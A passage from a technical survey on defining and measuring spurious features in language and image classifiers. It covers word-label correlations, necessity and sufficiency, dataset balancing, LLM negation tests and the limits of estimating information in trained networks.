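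Models learn these slight leanings. The researchers gave single-word inputs to a language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher on the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The researchers acknowledge that such inputs are very unnatural. A model given only "nobody" has no other evidence to use, so it could favour contradiction there and still classify whole sentences correctly.

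They also studied whether people can remove these correlations by editing examples and relabelling them. Under strong independence assumptions, this works if the edits change the label half the time. If every edit changes the label, a word that survives the edit carries its bias to the other label. In a set of yes/no questions, edits changed the label about 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no words in the edited questions showed a detectable bias. In a set of film reviews, the edits always changed the label, and the overall pattern of correlations remained.

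One of Gardner and colleagues' own examples suggests that the rule needs exceptions. They also tested pairs of verbs and prepositions on the task of deciding whether a phrase attaches to the verb or to the noun, as in "ate spaghetti with forks" and "ate spaghetti with meatballs". A phrase with "of" after "have" almost always attaches to the noun. This pair predicts the answer almost perfectly, but they say it is not an artifact because English grammar nearly determines the attachment, a judgement based on knowledge of English rather than on the statistic.

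### The pizza-and-sushi grammar

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, examines the proposal with a miniature grammar. Every sentence names a food, then has a linking phrase and an adjective, as in "the pizza turned out to be crispy and delicious". The sentiment depends only on the linking phrase and the adjective. The grammar generates the four combinations of food and sentiment with these probabilities:

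| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α = 0.8, then 90% of the sentences about pizza are positive. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence never changes its sentiment, so the label is counterfactually invariant to the food. A word can therefore help predict a label even if changing the word wouldn't change the label.

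The other half of the grammar shows the reverse case, in which negation and adjectives can meet the condition of Gardner and colleagues even though the label depends on both. A positive sentence has a plain linking phrase and a positive adjective ("was delicious") with probability β₊, and otherwise a negated phrase and a negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence has a plain phrase and a negative adjective with probability β₋, and otherwise a negated phrase and a positive adjective. If β₊ and β₋ are both 1/2, negation is equally common in positive and negative sentences, and so is each kind of adjective. Neither then predicts the sentiment alone, but removing the negation or reversing the adjective always changes it.

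Meeting the condition for every word in this way requires half of all sentences to contain a negation, far more than in ordinary writing. If writers instead negate 10% of sentences of each kind, so that β₊ = β₋ = 0.9, negation is still uninformative, but 90% of the sentences with a positive adjective are positive. This correlation exists only because negation is uncommon, and nobody has introduced a bias towards any food or opinion.

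Balancing the adjectives would make negation strongly predict the label. If 10% of positive sentences contain a negation, positive adjectives become uninformative only when 90% of negative sentences contain one. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) credit *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) with the general objection that making the labels uniform for one feature may skew them for others.

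Eisenstein concludes that individual words will correlate with labels except in very rare circumstances, so someone who knows the task has to pick out the correlations that matter. The most worrying are those where the label is also invariant to the word, as with "pizza". Customers in another set of reviews might prefer sushi, but the meaning of "delicious" is unlikely to change. Independence between a word and a label cannot replace this knowledge, and *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows more generally that independence conditions do not establish invariance.

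Gardner and colleagues still have a point about "delicious". A classifier that used only the adjective would be right 90% of the time when a tenth of the sentences contain a negation, and 50% when half do. Its errors come from ignoring the negation. A classifier that combines both words is right in either setting, even if it learned from data in which "delicious" predicts the label. Single-word correlations therefore show how well a model could score without combining words, which matters for judging a benchmark, but they don't show that a model should stop using those words.

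Neither independence nor invariance explains why researchers worry more about "wasn't" than about "delicious". As Eisenstein points out, both words can be informative and the label depends on both. Eisenstein suggests that considering many tasks together, and preferring that each feature be informative for only a few of them, might distinguish the two words.

### Necessary and sufficient features

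Two quantities from the study of causation describe how a label depends on a feature. They use counterfactual labels, where Y(Z = z) is the label an example would have if someone set feature Z to z.

The **probability of necessity** (PN) applies to examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if the feature changed:

PN = P(Y(Z ≠ z) ≠ y | Z = z, Y = y)

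The **probability of sufficiency** (PS) applies to examples that have neither. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label:

PS = P(Y(Z = z) = y | Z ≠ z, Y ≠ y)

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* uses PS to measure how non-spurious a representation is and PN to measure how efficient it is. A representation of "dog's face and four legs" is inefficient because a dog remains a dog after losing a leg. Both quantities depend on the population of images, so a causal definition still requires someone to choose a distribution. A dog's face has a low PN if most pictures without one show dogs looking away from the camera, since people will still label them as dogs, and a high PN if the pictures without one contain no dogs.

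Joshi and colleagues apply these quantities to words. They define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, averaged over contexts. Since context can modify the effect of almost any word, they accept that nearly every feature is somewhat spurious by this standard, and suggest treating features with a high PS as non-spurious in practice. They then split the spurious features by PN:

- **Irrelevant features** have low PN and low PS. In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", any other director's name would leave the sentiment positive.
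- **Necessary features** have high PN and low PS. If the premise is that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, "The differential will not grow" contradicts it, but it wouldn't without "not".

Whether a word is spurious can depend on the sentence. "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" would conflict with "The woman was happy" even without the word "not". But the sentiment of "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic" depends on which film the reviewer names.

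Joshi and colleagues also separate two sources of correlation between a feature and a label. A film's title may correlate with positive reviews because of how the reviews were collected, although the title has no effect on the sentiment. Negation can correlate with a label because it changes the meaning of the text. In natural language inference, the correlation between "not" and contradiction is partly an accident of data collection and partly legitimate, because negating a premise contradicts it.

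PS is not high for negation in this task. If adding "not" turns every entailed hypothesis into a contradiction and leaves every neutral one neutral, and if entailed and neutral hypotheses are equally common among those without negation, PS is roughly 1/2.

A feature's PN depends on what else may change along with the feature. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with word overlap, the share of words in the hypothesis that also occur in the premise. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Changing "doctor" to "guard" in the hypothesis lowers the overlap and makes the hypothesis neutral. Changing "The actor" to "An actor" also lowers the overlap, but the hypothesis is still entailed. Joshi and colleagues conclude that overlap has a high PN, because random replacements are rarely synonyms. If the overlap were lowered only by careful paraphrasing, its PN would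 be low.

The effect of negation also depends on what is held fixed. Removing "not" usually changes the label if the other words stay the same, but not if the sentence is paraphrased to keep its meaning, as when Zhou and colleagues compare "Don't worry" with "Be calm". However, a paraphrase can remove "delicious" just as easily, so allowing paraphrases makes almost any individual word dispensable.

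### Balancing the data and erasing the feature

The usual test for reliance on word overlap is HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, whether or not the premise entails the hypothesis. A model that predicts entailment from overlap alone will misclassify the non-entailed pairs. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with pairs from MultiNLI (MNLI) in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. They trained their two models on MNLI.

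| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI high overlap, entailed | MNLI high overlap, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

On the non-entailed pairs, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% in one test and 93.6% in the other, although overlap was high in both. HANS requires understanding passives and adverbs such as "probably", which are rare in MNLI. To change the label while keeping the overlap, a test writer has to change something else, and the model may fail on that instead. Still, almost all the errors on HANS are on non-entailed pairs. A model that failed only because of the grammar should also have made more mistakes on the entailed pairs, so overlap probably explains a good part of the failure.

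Joshi and colleagues created their own irrelevant feature by adding "!!" to the end of hypotheses. It appeared in 25% of the MNLI examples, and 90% of those were neutral. They then compared this feature with word overlap in three experiments.

In the first experiment, they balanced the labels within each group of examples, trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. For "!!", accuracy was similar on both groups. For overlap, models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailed ones, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. This is probably because the two groups require different knowledge. High-overlap pairs may require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while low-overlap pairs may require knowing that the northern part of Canada is cold. So we shouldn't expect balanced data to produce equal accuracy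 when the feature is necessary, and a gap between groups doesn't prove that the model relies on overlap as a shortcut.

The second experiment removed the feature from the representation by repeatedly training a linear classifier to recover it and deleting the direction the classifier used. After about 300 rounds, word overlap was much harder to recover, but task accuracy had also dropped sharply for the minority group, such as high-overlap pairs without entailment. Deleting so many directions could also destroy unrelated information, but that is a less likely explanation for the drop because removing "!!" had little effect on accuracy.

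The third experiment measured how easily a linear classifier could recover each feature after different kinds of training. The score is a compression ratio, and a higher ratio means the feature is easier to recover.

| Training method | Word overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling to balance the data | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

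Product of experts and debiased focal loss give more weight to examples in which the cue doesn't predict the label. None of the methods made overlap harder to recover. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to a necessary feature combining with others. For example, anyone who knows that a sentence contains "not good" also knows that it contains "not". They expected an irrelevant feature to become harder to recover once it stopped being useful. Subsampling had that effect on "!!", but product of experts had only a slight effect and debiased focal loss had none. The evidence for overlap is therefore more consistent than the evidence for "!!". The two features also differ in more than their PN, since overlap is a relation between two sentences and "!!" is a fixed string in a fixed place.

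### A label that requires negation

A small example shows what the conditional-entropy definition implies for a necessary feature. Suppose that these four sentences are equally common under the ideal distribution:

| Sentence | Negated | Adjective | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | No | Positive | Positive |
| The film was not good | Yes | Positive | Negative |
| The film was bad | No | Negative | Negative |
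| The film was not bad | Yes | Negative | Positive |

The sentiment is the XOR of negation and the adjective's polarity, up to the naming of the labels. Because every sentence has one correct label, the minimal sufficient statistic T is equivalent to the sentiment. Half of the positive sentences contain a negation, and so do half of the negative ones, so

H_ideal(negation | T) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit

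Under the definition of Zhou and colleagues, negation is therefore a spurious feature, with the same score as the background in a picture of a cow. But a classifier that ignores negation can be right only half the time, while one that uses both the negation and the adjective is always right. The adjective's polarity also has a conditional entropy of 1 bit, so the definition treats both features as spurious even though together they determine the label.

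The surplus can disappear once a network has computed the answer and kept only that, as it can with the beaks and feet of waterbirds. But erasing negation at an earlier layer because of a positive result there would reduce the best possible accuracy from 100% to 50%.

The other measures give a different result for this example. Like the background in the "typical scene" task, negation is uninformative alone but adds 1 bit once the other feature is known, in both training and deployment. It therefore satisfies Gardner and colleagues' condition and is not spurious under Tanaka and colleagues' definition.

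Both PN and PS equal 1, because removing the negation from a negated negative sentence always makes it positive, and adding one to a positive sentence without negation always makes it negative. A PS of 1 seems wrong for a word whose presence doesn't help predict the sentiment. PS is this high because it considers only sentences that don't already have the label, and in this example adding a negation always gives them the label. Adding "not" to a plain sentence chosen at random produces a negative sentence only half of the time. That probability seems closer to what Joshi and colleagues mean by calling negation necessary but insufficient.

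The difference affects one of their experiments, which used sequences of ten symbols. In one task, the label was 1 if the first two symbols matched. In the other, it was 1 if either the first two symbols matched or the symbol "2" was present, but not both. They present "2" as a necessary but spurious feature in the second task, although by their formula its PS is 1 and its spuriousness is zero. The result concerns necessity, and it is that the researchers could easily recover the presence of "2" from networks trained on the second task, even when "2" had no correlation with the label. In the first task, the presence of "2" became harder to recover as the correlation weakened.

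*Desiderata for Representation Learning* combines necessity and sufficiency in one number, the probability that the label responds both to adding the feature and to removing it. For negation and the negative label, this is 1/2, because negation makes a sentence negative only when the adjective is positive. Researchers usually can't observe this probability, so the paper derives a lower bound, the label's probability after adding the feature minus its probability after removing it. Here the bound is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so negation scored by itself appears to have no value. Features that work only in combination have to be scored with the paper's other version of the measure, which holds the other features fixed. With a positive adjective, the bound is then 1 − 0 = 1.

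Even when the data is biased, a model needs both "not" and the word it negates to predict sentiment. Suppose that "not good" is nine times as common as "not bad" in the training data. A rule that labels every negated sentence as negative is then right for 90% of them, but for only 50% under the ideal distribution. Balancing the data removes most of the benefit of this rule, while erasing "not" makes the correct rule impossible to learn. The definitions lead to the following recommendations, assuming that both the director's name and negation predict sentiment in the training data.

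| Definition | Director's name | Negation | Recommendation for negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word correlation (Gardner and colleagues) | Spurious | Spurious | Balance the data until the word alone predicts nothing |
| Correlation without a causal effect (Eisenstein) | Spurious | Not spurious if it changes the sentiment | Let predictions depend on it |
| Necessity and sufficiency (Joshi and colleagues) | Irrelevant | Necessary | Keep it, and train on more of its rare combinations |
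| Conditional entropy (Zhou and colleagues) | Spurious | Spurious | Discard it once the label is computed |
| Added information in training only (Tanaka and colleagues) | Spurious if the rest of the review is ambiguous | Not spurious | Keep it |

The advice in the third row is the most useful for language, because it identifies the failure as ignoring the rest of the sentence, but it also takes the most work to apply. Joshi and colleagues note that people must check edited examples to compute PN and PS, and that the categories do not directly show how to train a robust model.

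### Automatic searches for shortcuts

Recent tools try to find shortcuts without a predefined list. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts from a definition close to that of Gardner and colleagues, in which an attribute is spurious if its presence changes the probability of a label in the training data. A language model proposes surface patterns as short programs, and the researchers use statistical tests to select those linked to a label. A language model then rewrites examples to remove a pattern while preserving the relationship between the sentences. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the researchers conclude that the classifier uses the pattern.

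On MNLI, this procedure confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, including known cues from word overlap and negation. BERT relied on patterns linked to contradiction that did not affect RoBERTa. For sentiment classifiers, the procedure confirmed none of the patterns. So a correlation in the data is a poor guide to what a particular model uses, even when two models learn from the same examples.

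*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports a different outcome for another automatic search on MNLI. "No" appeared far more often in contradictions than in the comparison examples (46% versus 0% in one run), but the procedure never confirmed negation as a shortcut. In one run, a filter classified it as "core". In a later variant, the presence of "no" was statistically significant in all three runs but failed an audit in which a second automated judge rejected 8–12% of the edits. The search never proposed word overlap, because neither of its methods represented the relation between premise and hypothesis. The definitions disagree on whether someone can remove a negation without changing the content of the task, and the same question partly explains why the two tools disagree about negation.

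### Tests on large language models

Large language models do better on HANS than the models that Joshi and colleagues tested. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI without training on either. A BERT model trained on MNLI scored 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large models on sentence pairs with some words removed. To find out whether good scores on such pairs come from cues or from having seen the benchmark before, they built 368 new pairs from recent Wikipedia text. Some of the hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions and examples, while others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The table below gives the share of above-chance performance that several of the models retained.

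| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |

When the nouns were removed, all eight models retained more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs. None of the models could have seen these pairs, so memorisation cannot explain the difference. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes "not", "no" and "never", the advantage reversed in every model tested this way. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the reversal to the loss of the cue. But removing "not" from a contradiction also removes part of its meaning, so a model that understood negation perfectly would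 lose accuracy too. The comparison without nouns is better evidence that the models can use such cues, though it only shows how they behave when the nouns are missing. They scored between 93% and 98% on intact cue-free pairs, so they don't need the cues. Most of the new pairs had only one human annotator, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer.

For irrelevant features, a good test changes the feature and checks that the answer stays the same. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The researchers changed a document's style, format, sentence order, source or metadata while preserving its meaning, and compared the answers of two small open models before and after. Some changes corrected more answers than they made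 wrong. Overall accuracy can hide this sensitivity because gains and losses cancel out. Whether a feature is irrelevant also depends on the question. A document's date did not matter for most of the questions they used, but the researchers note that it could for questions about current events.

Necessity and sufficiency can also differ in a model's decisions. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) examined the three features that a language model cited in explaining each decision. The features most likely to change the decision when altered (necessity) were not always the ones most likely to preserve it when kept (sufficiency). The average correlation between the order in which a model listed the features and their measured importance ranged from 0.014 to 0.755, depending on the model, the task and whether importance was measured by necessity or sufficiency.

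A test of a necessary feature has to check that the answer changes when the feature does. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and added a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" The eight models they tested repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, including 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Such questions are unusual and have countless correct answers, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary text. They still show that the models gave "not" too little weight, and a model made fully invariant to the word would answer "Madrid" every time. Negation first became a standard example of a shortcut for the opposite reason, which was that models relied on it too much.

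Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced the computations inside four open models and found that negation works by suppressing the original answer and promoting a favoured alternative of the same type, such as "Paris". If the suppression is too weak, the model repeats its original answer. They propose a training objective that requires a larger shift away from answers in which the model was more confident. It reduced these failures and harmed general abilities less than standard fine-tuning did.

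## Estimating the quantities in trained networks

The distributions in the cow and camel examples were small enough to write out in a table. A trained network turns each image or sentence into hundreds of real numbers, and researchers see only a sample of its inputs. Even if researchers had examples from the ideal distribution and knew the core features, some quantities in the definitions would have no useful value, and others would be impossible to test without further assumptions.

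### Entropy depends on the bins

A real number can hold unlimited information. Suppose one unit of a network records the brightness of the background, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its entropy is 1 bit if we divide the range into 2 bins, 3.3 bits with 10 bins and 10 bits with 1,000 bins, and it keeps growing as the bins get narrower. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* that if a network adds no noise to its computations, the mutual information between a continuous input and a hidden layer is generally infinite. The conditional entropy of Zhou and colleagues has the same problem, because a label or another coarse statistic does not exactly determine a continuous activation.

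Real datasets are finite, so the infinite value becomes a constant. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) consider networks with strictly increasing activation functions, such as tanh. For almost all weights, such a network gives every distinct input a distinct representation. For the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, the representation therefore has log₂ 4,795 ≈ 12.2 bits. The label accounts for 0.8 of them, leaving a surplus of 11.4 bits. A network with random weights has the same surplus, so it can't be used to measure what training did.

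To get a number that varies, researchers usually sort each unit's activity into bins. The result then depends on the bins. Suppose a unit computes

h = S + 0.01 × A

where S is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and A is 1 for pasture and 0 for sand. The unit stores the background faintly, so under the ideal distribution the exact value of H(h|S) is 1 bit. Binning gives the following.

| How the unit is binned | H(binned h \| S) |
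|---|---|
| Bins of width 0.5, starting at 0 | 0 bits |
| Bins of width 0.005, starting at 0 | 1 bit |
| Bins of width 0.5, starting at 0.005 | 1 bit |
| Bins of width 0.5, starting at 0, after multiplying h by 100 | 1 bit |

The last change need not affect the network's output, because dividing the next layer's weight by 100 cancels it for every input. Saxe and colleagues give a similar example in which rescaling two weights changes the measured information but not the function. An estimate using the wide bins in the first row would miss a background that the next layer could recover by multiplying.

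Binning can also make information appear to vanish during training. Let the input be a standard normal variable X, let h = tanh(wX), and use four equal bins between −1 and 1. The binned unit has 1.00 bits of information about X when w = 0.1, 1.98 bits when w = 1 and 1.26 bits when w = 10, although h determines X exactly in all three cases. The value falls at w = 10 because the large weight pushes most activations towards −1 or 1, into the two outer bins.

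For their theorem, Zhou and colleagues relied on earlier work suggesting that networks compress their inputs as they train. Saxe and colleagues reproduced that compression in tanh networks when they grouped activity values into 30 equal bins. It disappeared from most layers when they spaced the bin edges differently, and they did not find it in networks using ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that ReLU networks do compress, and that fixed bins underestimate this compared with bins that adapt to the spread of the activity. Goldfeld and colleagues offer the most convincing explanation, that binned estimates measure how tightly the representations of each class cluster. Training does cause this clustering, but tightly clustered representations can still encode a spurious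 feature such as an image's background.

Some evidence suggests that networks compress selectively. When Saxe and colleagues gave networks an input with separate relevant and irrelevant parts, the measured information about the irrelevant part fell during training, while the measured information about the whole input rose. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training suppresses irrelevant properties without removing them.

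To make the bins less arbitrary, Goldfeld and colleagues add random noise to every hidden unit, so that neither the network nor the researcher can use differences smaller than the noise. A little noise barely affected accuracy on handwritten digits. A network made about 50 errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, but 2,200 with noise of 0.5. However, the number of samples needed for the estimate grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer. Even for a small network, guaranteeing an error of about a tenth of the range of interest required 4 billion samples, though 4 million were enough in practice.

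*Information Bottleneck* (2021) instead computes the quantities exactly in networks whose units can take only a few values. A layer of d units with m values each can hold at most d log₂ m bits, but this limit is rarely tight. For example, a layer of 512 two-valued units can hold up to 512 bits, but distinguishing all the Waterbirds training images takes only 12.2 bits.

Using the exact information as a training penalty doesn't work either. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, show that for networks without noise, the objective is either infinite for almost all weights or constant over whole regions of them, so gradient descent has no useful gradient.

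The robust representation T is also difficult to estimate. It depends on the label probabilities for each input, but as Kolchinsky and colleagues point out, each input usually occurs once in a training set, with one label. The observed label probabilities are therefore 0 or 1, and T reduces to the label even if the true labels are noisy. Avoiding this requires either several labels per input or a model that pools similar inputs. If a model is used, T depends on that model.

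These problems mostly concern the total information in a representation. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) calls it "problematic, if not futile" to estimate the information a deterministic network holds about its input, but notes that information about a class label is finite and can be estimated. The same is true of information about any cue with a few possible values. If there are two backgrounds, a representation can hold at most 1 bit about which one is present, however many units it has. A researcher who names the cue in advance can therefore estimate the information about it, but the estimate doesn't cover cues that nobody has thought of, which the original definition does.

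### How much information a sample can certify

Finite values can still be out of reach. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that takes N examples and returns a lower bound on the mutual information between two variables. They require the bound to be correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. With at least 50 examples, such a procedure will almost always (with probability at least 0.96) return a number no greater than

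2 ln N + 5

The limit is in nats, the unit that results from natural logarithms, and 1 nat is 1.44 bits. The limit is about 32 bits for 4,795 examples and 47 bits for a million. Certifying 100 bits would take at least 90 trillion examples.

The proof uses the birthday problem. If you draw N values at random from a pool much larger than N², you will probably see no repeats. A pool of that size and an infinitely larger pool therefore produce samples that look the same, but the second has far more entropy. A lower bound that must be correct for both can't exceed the entropy of the smaller pool.

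The limit restricts claims about large quantities, such as the total information in a layer. For example, a sample can't certify that one representation has 200 bits of surplus and another 300. One can still measure whether a representation holds 0.1 or 0.9 bits about a two-valued background. One can also show that the conditional entropy of Zhou and colleagues is positive by finding two inputs that T merges and the representation separates. McAllester and Stratos note that procedures without a guarantee may still be useful, and propose one that subtracts two estimated entropies. Stronger assumptions about the distribution can also avoid the limit.

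Their paper also corrects a claim about MINE, a popular estimator that several studies of spurious features use. MINE trains a network f to give high scores to real pairs, such as an image's representation and its own background, and low scores to pairs shuffled at random. It then computes

average of f over real pairs − ln(average of e^f over shuffled pairs)

With unlimited data, this estimate never exceeds the true mutual information. With a finite sample it can, because a few rare shuffled pairs with very high scores can dominate the second average, and the sample may not include them. An event with probability 1/N is missing from a sample of N at least a quarter of the time. The original paper claimed that the number of examples needed grows only moderately, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof. The corrected number grows exponentially with the range of the scores.

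### Testing whether a cue adds anything

Tanaka and colleagues' definition requires that, in deployment, a spurious cue A add no information about the label Y beyond what the core features C provide. Checking this requires a conditional independence test. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no general test of this kind can work when C is continuous. A test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time under every distribution in which the cue adds nothing will also detect a cue that does add something at most 5% of the time, regardless of the sample size or the strength of dependence.

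Testing whether the background helps predict the label given C is difficult when C is continuous, because no value of C occurs twice. Suppose the background does help. Another distribution can produce almost identical samples while encoding the background in the distant decimal places of C. In that distribution the background adds nothing, because C already contains it. A test that avoids false positives there cannot detect the background's contribution in the original case.

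Researchers can rule out such distributions by assuming that the label and the cue vary smoothly with C. That seems reasonable for the size of a bird, but less so for raw pixels, since networks can read a picture's compression settings from traces invisible to people. The theorem also has two useful exceptions:

- **The conditioning variable takes only a few values.** One can then test for ordinary independence within each value. To find out whether a representation holds information about the background beyond the label, for example, one can shuffle the backgrounds among the waterbirds and among the landbirds, and see whether a classifier finds the real pairing easier to learn.
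- **The distribution of the cue given C is known.** In a dataset such as Waterbirds, the people who pasted the birds onto backgrounds also chose the odds, so they know how likely each background is for each bird.

For other cases, Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure. One trains a model to predict the cue from C and another to predict the label from C, then averages the product of their errors:

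average of (A − predicted A) × (Y − predicted Y)

If the background adds nothing, the errors should be unrelated and the average should be close to zero. The test is valid if the product of the two models' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of examples. The user therefore has to judge how well two regressions predict, which is a more familiar task than judging an entire joint distribution.

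The measure can miss dependence that changes direction. In the "typical scene" task, a cow is typical on pasture and a camel on sand. The product of the errors averages +1/4 for cows and −1/4 for camels, so the overall average is zero even though the background adds 1 bit of information once the shape is known. A result near zero is therefore weak evidence against dependence on cues that work in combination, such as negation in language.

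### Estimating conditional mutual information

*Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* avoids a continuous conditioning variable by conditioning on the label. For a representation T′ and a named cue A, its measure is

I(T′;A|Y) = I(T′;A,Y) − I(T′;Y)

The information that the representation holds about the background beyond what the label reveals is at most H(A|Y), so it is finite. Beak length counts toward it only if it helps predict the background within a class.

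The information that a representation carries about a spurious feature, given the label, depends on the data distribution as well as the network. In the Waterbirds training data, the label leaves only 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the background, so a representation that stores the background perfectly scores 0.29 bits. On the balanced test data, the same representation scores 1 bit. A low score on biased data can therefore occur because the label nearly determines the background, even if the representation stores the background well.

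The paper estimates each of the two terms with MINE. Each estimate is designed as a lower bound, so their difference is neither a lower nor an upper bound. When the paper uses the measure as a training penalty, it replaces the difference with the single term I(T′,Y;A), which differs from the desired quantity only by I(Y;A), a constant of the dataset. Training then adjusts the network to lower the estimate and the estimator to raise it. If the estimator is weak, the network could lower the estimate by encoding the cue in a form the estimator doesn't detect, without removing it.

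If we want to know how much a cue adds about the label beyond the core features, the quantity is I(Y;A|C), and C is usually continuous. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, estimate this quantity with a person's group as A and the other facts available to a decision-maker as C. They fit a model of the joint probabilities of A and Y given C on one part of the data. The simplest estimate is then an average over the other part:

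average of log [ p(A,Y|C) / (p(A|C) × p(Y|C)) ]

This estimate can be negative, although the true quantity can't. Their preferred method, a form of targeted learning, adjusts the fitted probabilities until the main part of the estimated bias is about zero. This adjustment also keeps the estimate from falling below zero.

Confidence intervals for both the simple and targeted estimates can be unreliable when the cue adds nothing. The usual formula relies on how much the contributions of individual examples vary, but at exact conditional independence every true contribution is zero, so the formula isn't justified. In a simulation with 5,000 examples in which the group added nothing, the simple estimate's intervals contained the true value 3% of the time. The targeted estimate's intervals contained it 97% of the time, but a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% raised false alarms in 9%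 of runs. In a second simulation with 10,000 examples, the same test raised none. A small targeted estimate can therefore describe a dataset, but it isn't proof that a cue is harmless in deployment.

The answer also depends on what C includes. Leaving out variables that influence both the cue and the outcome makes the cue informative. In the first simulation, there were five such variables, and the group added nothing only after the researchers had included all five. Including too much in C can hide a cue. In a well-known set of US census data, the targeted estimate of what gender adds about having an income above $50,000 was about a thousandth of a bit, even though the predicted chance of such an income differed between men and women by 18 percentage points. The other variables included family relationship, whose values, such as "husband" and "wife", reveal gender for many people. Similarly,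 an image of a bird that still includes a rim of the original background could hide the background's contribution.

### Usable information

A quantity that depends on an arbitrary bin width or an untestable assumption is awkward to report. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the dependence explicit. They choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and measure how much an input helps the best member of the family:

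H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log f(y|x) that any f in V achieves

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y) is the same minimum when the predictor has no access to the input. The family V must include predictors that ignore their input, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictors with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, usable information is proportional to R², the share of variation explained.

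Encryption shows the difference between mutual information and usable information. An encrypted message holds as much information about its subject as the original text does, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader cannot use that information. Decryption therefore creates usable information, although no computation can increase mutual information.

Ordinary network layers can also make information linearly usable. Suppose a representation of the four film sentences from the earlier example has one unit for negation and one for the adjective's polarity. Together the units hold 1 bit about the sentiment, but a linear classifier can't do better than guessing, so the linearly usable information is 0. If the next layer multiplies the two units (coded as +1 and −1), the product has 1 linearly usable bit. A low score from a linear classifier therefore doesn't show that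 information is missing, and the same representation can have a different score for each family of classifiers.

In return for this dependence, usable information is easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate from N examples is within

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

of the true value. Here R measures how easily the family can fit random noise, and B is the largest size of any log-probability. Both the family and the number of examples are known, and nothing in the bound requires bins. The guarantee is still loose for small datasets. For 4,795 examples, 95% confidence and predictors that never assign a probability below 1%, the second term alone is about half a bit. Actual errors are usually much smaller than such worst-case bounds, but a difference of 0.1 bits between two models would need other support, such as repeated runs on new samples.

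### Probing beyond a baseline

The usual way to look for a cue in a representation is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the cue from the representation. The probe's accuracy is misleading if the cue and the label are correlated. Suppose the two labels are equally common and the cue is the background, which matches the label 95% of the time. A probe can then predict the background with 95% accuracy from a representation that encodes only the label.

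Conditional usable information corrects for this by comparing two probes. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses it to check datasets for unwanted cues, credits the idea to Hewitt and colleagues (2021). One probe receives a baseline B, and the other receives the baseline and the representation:

I_V(T′→A|B) = H_V(A|B) − H_V(A|B,T′)

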